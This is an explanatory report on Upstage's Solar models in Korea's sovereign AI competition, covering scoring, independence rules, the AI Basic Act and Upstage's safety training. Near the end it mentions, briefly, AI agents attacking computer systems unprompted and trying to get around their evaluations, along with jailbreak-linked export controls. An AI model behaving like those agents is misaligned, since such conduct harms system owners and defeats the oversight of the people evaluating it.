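The ministry had planned to drop one team in January 2026 but dropped two. LG AI Research came first, with 31.6 of 35 points from the experts and all 25 from the users. The ministry did not publish Upstage's total score. Upstage's best published result was full marks, which LG also received, on five benchmarks that compared each team's model with a foreign model the team had chosen as a target.

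NC AI was eliminated because of its low scores. Naver Cloud scored well enough to continue but failed the independence test because its model included encoders (components that convert video and sound into a form the model can use) whose weights came unchanged from another developer's open model. Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones were a small part of the system, but the evaluation had already ended (Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026)).

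The same review cleared Upstage. The ministry said that every team except Naver had designed its model and trained the weights itself. Some evaluators criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom had credited their references, but the experts broadly agreed that this was an ethical shortcoming and no reason to eliminate either team.

The ministry then opened the vacant place to new applicants and the two eliminated teams. Naver Cloud, NC AI and the internet company Kakao all said they were not considering applying, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). Motif Technologies, a Korean start-up, won the place.

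### What makes a model home-grown?

The independence rule covers the origin of a model's weights but not of its training text. Other developers' open models wrote part of the synthetic training text for Solar Open 1. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report*, synthetic text made up about 80% of the 1.15 trillion tokens prepared for a late training stage devoted largely to reasoning. For difficult questions, Upstage had open models write several solutions and combined two to five of them into one document.

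Upstage also made limited use of GLM-4.5-Air. It collected answers from that model, from a Chinese Qwen model and from Solar Pro 2, and used them to train a classifier that estimates how hard a question is. Upstage then used the classifier to help select training material. This is very different from copying GLM's weights, and Upstage disclosed it in its report of 5 January.

A ministry official explained Naver's elimination by objecting to "free-riding on someone else's training experience". Synthetic text can be a milder form of this, since a model trained on another model's solutions benefits from the training behind them. But the ministry has a good reason to treat text differently. It wants Korea to be able to keep developing and running a model whatever happens abroad, and nobody can take away text that Upstage already has. Upstage also says it used only models whose licences permit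 this use. The dependence would become a problem later if foreign developers stopped releasing strong open models and Upstage had to produce better training text without them.

Upstage copied 2.3% of Solar Open 2's starting parameters from Solar Open 1. KoreaTechDesk described the ministry's standard as excluding any reuse of pre-trained weights. Taken literally, that would disqualify Solar Open 2. But the copied weights came from Upstage's own training, so it was not free-riding on another developer's work, and the model passed the second evaluation.

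Others care less about where a model comes from. Kwon Sunil, an Upstage vice-president, told Asia Economy in 2025 that sovereign AI means building a model at the global frontier and leading in the technology, not making one that merely works well in Korean. Choi Byung-ho of Korea University's AI research institute wants a reasonably intelligent model that suits Korea's language, culture, factories and security needs (서 (2026), in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*). Both Solar Open models are home-grown under the programme's rule, but given their synthetic data and American chips, they are not independent of foreign AI in any wider sense.

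### The second round

In August 2026, LG, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced, and Motif was eliminated. For this round, the ministry based 25 of the 40 benchmark points on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and the other 15 on tests by a Korean state agency. It also added a panel of 185 members of the public, who awarded 10 of the 25 user points.

| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
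|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif had the best benchmark results, and LG would have been eliminated if only benchmarks had counted. Motif scored 1.9 points more than Upstage on benchmarks, but 2.0 fewer with the experts and 4.0 fewer with the users. Motif had also designed its own architecture, tokenizer and training software. Independence seems to have been mainly a condition of entry, with little extra credit for developing more in-house.

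Upstage's acquisitions probably helped it in the evaluation. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reported that evaluators praised Upstage for using Daum, the Timely agent service and FuriosaAI's Korean chips to build a complete domestic system. Still, its score from users was only the third highest, slightly above the average of 17.6.

The ministry at first announced only which teams had advanced. After criticism, it named the leader in each category on 20 August (Money Today, *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models*, 2026). A week later Motif asked for the full results and the other teams agreed, so the ministry released all the scores (최, 안 and 서, *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, 2026). Motif had first accepted its elimination but then lodged a formal objection, though it ruled out returning for the third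 round (유, *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*, 2026). The same three teams were still in the competition at the end of September.

### Upstage's 99% target

In August 2025 Kwon set a goal of over 99% of the performance of the world's best models, above the government's target of 95%. He also put Upstage's chance of reaching the final at 99%. A year later Solar Open 2 scored 37 points on the Intelligence Index, about 59% of Claude Opus's 63. By the ministry's calculation, the 95% target required more than 57 points, and none of the four Korean models came close.

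A model with twice the index points isn't necessarily twice as capable, so 59% is only a rough guide, but the shortfall is too large for this to matter. Part of the shortfall arose because the leading models improved so quickly. GPT-5 was new when Kwon spoke, and by June 2026 the Korean press was comparing a preview of Solar Open 2 with it, so Upstage may have come near the frontier as it stood in August 2025. In January, Upstage received full marks for matching a target model it had chosen itself, which shows how much such percentages depend on the model used for comparison.

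### The third round

The ministry intends to cut the three teams to two early in 2027, according to 박 (2026), *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*. In January 2026 it had expected to make the cut by the end of that year. Upstage says it will use the round to improve the model for everyday use through Daum and its partners' services, and add more Asian languages (안 and 서 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*).

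The success of that plan could depend on the scoring, which the ministry had not settled at the end of September. Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, proposed limiting foreign indices such as Artificial Analysis's to 20–30% of the marks, so that public money is not spent on climbing a foreign leaderboard. That index already counts for 25%, so the limit would change little. He also wants usefulness judged by measures such as response times and running costs instead of users' impressions. Park Seung-hee, an executive at the data company Nara Knowledge Information, pointed out that the marks users give can depend on the interface and tools around a model. Upstage could lose some of the benefit of owning Daum if evaluators judged the model separately from its interface and tools.

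A larger uncertainty is what the finalists will win. Officials are considering putting the state's limited resources into a single frontier model, possibly through a special-purpose company. 김 (2026) reported in *"독파모 중단 없다"…과기정통부, 3차 평가 예정대로 추진* that the ministry denied reports that it would cancel the third round to do so. But the ministry has not decided whether the two finalists would build that model or have to apply again.

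### Ha Jung-woo's shares

Ha Jung-woo, the president's senior secretary for AI when Upstage passed the first round, once owned shares in the company. This raised the question of a conflict of interest, because Upstage was competing for state support. He had left the post by June 2026.

Asked about it at the press event on 16 June, Kim said that Ha held no Upstage shares. As Kim understood it, Ha had disposed of them all and had no connection with the current shareholders (안 (2026), in *'美 미토스 사태'가 낳은 교훈⋯업스테이지 대표 "정부 지원 10배 늘려야"*). Kim did not say when Ha disposed of the shares or on what terms, which matter more for a conflict of interest than whether he still held any in June. 안's report includes no reply from Ha and mentions no official finding.

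While in office, Ha commented publicly on Upstage when the GLM dispute ended in January, endorsing the minister's remarks and praising the "clean resolution". His comments are not evidence that he influenced the competition. The science ministry ran the evaluations, and in August outside experts and users awarded 60 of the 100 points.

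## What do Upstage's leaders say about sovereignty, safety and regulation, and what does the company do?

Kim Sung-hoon argues that Korea needs its own advanced AI because foreign governments can cut off access to theirs, and that Korea should catch up before it considers slowing down. His company trains Solar to refuse harmful requests, but its technical reports contain few measurements of how well this works. Some duties in the AI Basic Act, Korea's general AI law, could apply to Upstage's services, but Solar's training falls far below the threshold for the Act's extra duties on very large models.

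### Kim's case for sovereign AI

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied in the United States and abroad, and covered Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

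At Upstage's press event four days later, Kim cited the order as proof that foreign suppliers could cut Korea off, and called AI a national strategic asset. He expected some people to suggest using Chinese models instead, but said China could cut Korea off too. According to 안, he then asked the government for at least ten times its current support. He said the processors it was already providing were timely but too few. Digital Today reported both remarks in English.

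The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The headline links the controls to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

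These events support Kim's premise. A Korean business that had built a service on Fable 5 lost it overnight, and could not have known that the block would last only 18 days. The events offer less support for his rejection of Chinese models. The US order worked because Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls. Many Chinese models have open weights, so a Korean company that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever the Chinese government decides. The government could still withhold the next version, which would matter more as the old one became outdated.

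Solar could not have fully replaced what Anthropic's customers lost. Kim told the press that sovereign AI was catching up with the frontier. Upstage cited a score of 98% for the Solar Open 2 preview on Tau2-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, against 98.5% for Fable 5. When models score this close to the maximum, the test can't show how far apart they are. On the broader Intelligence Index, the released version of Solar Open 2 was far behind Anthropic's Claude Opus. A weaker domestic model is still useful as a fallback, especially for routine work in Korean.

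The risk of being cut off does not by itself justify a tenfold increase. Ten times what the state is spending on processors in the third round would be about 400 billion won per team, or 1.2 trillion won for all three. Whether that is good value depends on how close to the frontier it would bring a Korean model, and Kim gave no estimate of this in either report of the event. He also has an interest in the increase, since Upstage would receive part of the money.

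Kim also sees a commercial opportunity in sovereignty. In a Korean proverb, the shrimp gets hurt when whales fight. Kim said that Korea should become a big shrimp, meaning a neutral supplier between the United States and China. He said that many countries in Europe, the Middle East and Asia were contacting Upstage about designing AI together, but the reports don't name them. These countries would have reason to ask whether Korea could cut them off too, and offering open weights would be a good way to reassure them.

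Upstage itself once relied on a foreign model for a popular product. Its AskUp chatbot, launched on the KakaoTalk messaging service, combined the company's text-recognition software with OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to an Upstage press release (2023).

### Should Korea slow down?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that AI was beginning to speed up AI research itself, known as recursive self-improvement. He also pointed to AI agents that had attacked computer systems without being told to or had tried to get around their evaluations. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed sympathy the same day. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed a coordinated slowdown or doubted it would work. Lee Seong-yeop, a professor at Korea University, recounted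 the dispute in a column, 전자신문's *[ET시론]AI 속도조절의 필요성과 실현가능성* (2026).

The National AI Strategy Committee, which advises on and coordinates Korean AI policy, held a seminar on the question on 1 October. According to iNews24, Kim said there that AI was moving beyond superintelligence to systems that evolve by themselves. He argued that if Korea slowed down, its gap with the large foreign companies could become permanent and it could become more dependent on them. He said Korea should therefore acquire self-evolving AI first and only then consider slowing down, for instance by introducing safeguards in line with global trends.

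He has a good case against Korea slowing down alone. Every Korean model is well behind the frontier, so the dangers Amodei described would probably arise elsewhere first, whatever Korea did. Slowing down alone would hurt Korea and make the world little safer. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, had made a similar point on 16 September, when he said that a leading country adjusting its pace was very different from a country doing so while still catching up (in 박 (2026), *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지*).

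But Amodei's essay was about the pace of frontier AI development. If the leading developers slowed down together, the companies behind them would have more time to catch up, which could narrow the gap that worries Kim. Kim's argument therefore gives Korea no reason to oppose an agreement among the leading developers, as long as it leaves other companies room to catch up.

Kim's proposed order is harder to defend. He would wait to consider safeguards until Korea had AI that improves itself, which is one of the developments that led Amodei to call for restraint. Korea would then first test its safeguards on its most dangerous systems. It might also be hard to tell when Korea had caught up, since the leading models keep improving. Other countries behind the frontier could make the same argument, and if they all waited for a global trend, one might not emerge.

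Many safeguards can also start during the catch-up without slowing it much. A developer can limit which systems an agent may enter, or test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Bae rejected a slowdown but wanted working safeguards alongside faster development. At the seminar, Lee Han-ul, a vice-president of the AI security company AIM Intelligence, urged Korea to build its own capacity to evaluate and control AI models while pursuing international cooperation. That capacity would also serve sovereignty, because a country that cannot test a model has to rely on its developer's claims about safety.

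Ha Jung-woo, a former Upstage shareholder and now the committee's full-time vice-chairman, called safe frontier AI a necessity for Korea. Choi Dae-sun, who heads an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, said the law's existing categories, which depend on how people use a system or how much computing went into it, could not adequately manage frontier models whose abilities are broad and hard to predict.

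### What the AI Basic Act requires

The AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. It covers companies that develop AI and companies that build it into products. Upstage does both, since it trains Solar and uses it to run Daum's AI Overview. The law also applies to Upstage's overseas competitors if their AI affects users in Korea.

Disclosure duties are the most likely to affect Upstage day to day. A company must tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI, and must label what the AI produces. The notice must be especially clear when generated sound, images or video could pass for human work. Daum must therefore tell readers that AI wrote the summary above their search results.

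Heavier duties apply to "high-impact" AI, which can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The law firm Cooley lists healthcare, energy, transport, hiring and biometric analysis among the sectors covered. Before deployment, a company must work out whether its system belongs in this group, and it can ask the science ministry to decide. If the system does belong, the company must:

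- explain its results, the main criteria behind them and, in summary, its training data
- draw up a plan to protect users
- allow people to supervise the system and intervene
- keep records of its safety measures.

It must also try to assess the effects on basic rights. Software that reads invoices would probably not qualify, but a medical service that one of Upstage's partners built on Solar might. Upstage Studio already has one form of the required supervision, since a person checks the result of each step.

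The Act's safety duties for "high-performance" AI depend on how much computation was used in training. The ministry set the threshold at 10²⁶ total operations in its notice of the enforcement decree, which supplies the Act's technical details. Developers above the threshold may have to manage risks throughout a system's life and report the results to the ministry. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) gives the figure as operations per second, but that would measure a computer's speed rather than the amount of training.

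A common rule gives a rough estimate of the operations used in training:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Solar Open 1 has 12 billion active parameters and was trained on 19.7 trillion tokens, which took about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, or 1/70 of the threshold. Solar Open 2 has 15 billion active parameters and was trained on about 11.9 trillion tokens, which took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, or 1/93 of the threshold.

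These estimates leave out later stages, such as reinforcement learning. Solar Open 1's next stage, on 1.15 trillion tokens, added about 6% to the computing used in the main run. Its later training would have had to use about 70 times as much computing in total as the main run to reach the threshold, which is very unlikely.

If the government gave Upstage the tenfold support Kim wants, the company's next models could come within reach of the Act's safety duties. At the speed Upstage reached when training Solar Open 1, the 1,000 processors that each team now receives would take about six years to perform 10²⁶ operations. With 10,000 processors, it would take a little over seven months.

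The two models also illustrate Choi's criticism of computing thresholds. Solar Open 2 took about a quarter less computing to pre-train than Solar Open 1, yet it is far better at fixing real software. Better data, a new design and more elaborate later training can make a model much more capable without bringing it closer to the threshold.

### Enforcement and proposed changes

The government has promised not to impose fines for at least a year after the Act took effect, so none are expected before late January 2027. Companies could be fined up to 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars) for failing to tell users about AI or for disobeying a corrective order. That maximum is about 0.005% of what Upstage raised in spring 2026. The ministry can also suspend a service that threatens safety, and losing a major service would hurt Upstage far more than a fine.

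Businesses and civil society groups both dislike the Act, for different reasons. In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups said they were not ready to comply. Smaller companies often lack the legal staff to work out vague definitions such as "high-impact". Civil society groups say the law does too little to protect people from harm. Critics also object that it requires plans and reports from companies but barely addresses whether the resulting systems are safe. Lee recommends clearer definitions, larger penalties and enforcement in phases.

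Members of the National Assembly proposed nine amendments between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. All nine were still pending in early August. Several could affect Upstage:

| Lead sponsor | Proposed change | Possible effect on Upstage |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Sung-won | Let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety | Could cover a future Solar whatever its training computation |
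| Kim Hyun | Make companies set limits on agents' permissions and manage the risks of connecting them to other systems | Would affect Timely and agents that run on Solar |
| Chae Hyun-il | Require security reviews and access controls when public bodies use AI | Would affect Timely's many public customers |
| Lee Hoon-ki | State that developers may use training data that is not personal information | Could make it clearer which Daum posts Upstage may use |
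| Ahn Cheol-soo | Make developers add machine-readable labels and service operators add visible ones | Would give Upstage both duties |

Kim Sung-won's bill comes closest to addressing Choi's objection because it would let the state act on the danger a model poses. Kim Hyun's bill covers the kind of incident Amodei described, in which an agent enters systems nobody told it to enter.

Upstage took an early policy position on training data in March 2023, when the Personal Information Protection Commission, Korea's privacy regulator, met online companies including Naver, Kakao and Coupang. Han Ji-yoon, who led Upstage's data team, was the only company representative to give a presentation. She called for measures to stop sensitive information leaking from the large datasets used to train AI. Upstage did not say in its announcement what those measures should be. The issue has become more important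 to the company since it bought Daum's archive.

### How Upstage trains Solar to be safe

For Solar Open 1, Upstage listed 38 categories of risk, including weapons, fraud, child safety, surveillance, political manipulation and unqualified professional advice. It then decided how the model should respond to each. The *Solar Open Technical Report* describes two main approaches.

When a request is clearly harmful, the model refuses and suggests something safer. In one example, a user asks which materials bombs usually contain. The model declines, explains the legal and physical dangers, and suggests studying the chemistry of explosions through university courses. In another, someone claiming to be a journalist asks how to get into the systems of government financial institutions. The model refuses and offers to discuss general principles of computer security.

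The other approach, "safe completion", is for subjects on which a plain refusal could do harm. If a user mentions suicide, the model gives support and details of crisis lines but no information that would help the person carry it out. If a user asks for a story in which a character overcomes problems through self-harm, it proposes one in which the character seeks professional help. Upstage also uses this approach for political controversies, on which the model gives balanced information.

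Safety training can make a model so cautious that it refuses harmless questions containing alarming words. To prevent this, Upstage used WildGuardMix, a public dataset, as a source of harmless questions that look dangerous, and wrote suitable answers to them. For example, a model should answer a medical researcher's question about a poison. Later, Upstage trained the model to prefer the better answer in each of a set of pairs, with scenarios from all 38 categories. It included some reasoning exercises so that the model would not lose ability.

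The report's tests cover knowledge, reasoning, coding and other abilities, but none measures how often the model helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Upstage could have measured both by setting aside some of the harmful and harmless examples it had written for training.

Upstage merged twelve specialist models into Solar Open 2, including one for safety. During the merging, each training prompt went to only one specialist. A coding task would normally have gone to a coding specialist, so the safety specialist would not have directly influenced how the model behaved on that task. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* does not measure how well safe behaviour carries over from conversation to the long tasks for which Upstage designed the model.

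Some of the agent training bears on safety. In simulated customer service, Upstage gave the model written rules and real database tools, and included customers who could not prove their identity. A bank's agent must learn not to act for such a customer, however reasonable the request sounds. For software repair, Upstage removed each project's version history so that the model had to solve the problem rather than look up the answer. This also avoids rewarding the model for finding a way round the task.

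The only published safety result for Solar Open 2 comes from Upstage's blind comparison with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Korean conversations. Solar's largest leads were in alignment, honesty and safety. Upstage attributes this to knowledge of Korean norms, including which requests Koreans would consider harmful. This explanation is plausible, and the advantage is useful for a Korean service. However, the judges chose the better of two answers, and a model can win that way while still giving dangerous help to a determined user.

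Anyone who downloads Solar's open weights can train the model further and weaken the refusals it learned in Upstage's safety training. Testing before release is therefore more important, because Upstage cannot recall the copies. Anthropic was able to switch its model off for everyone in June, but Upstage could not do the same with Solar.
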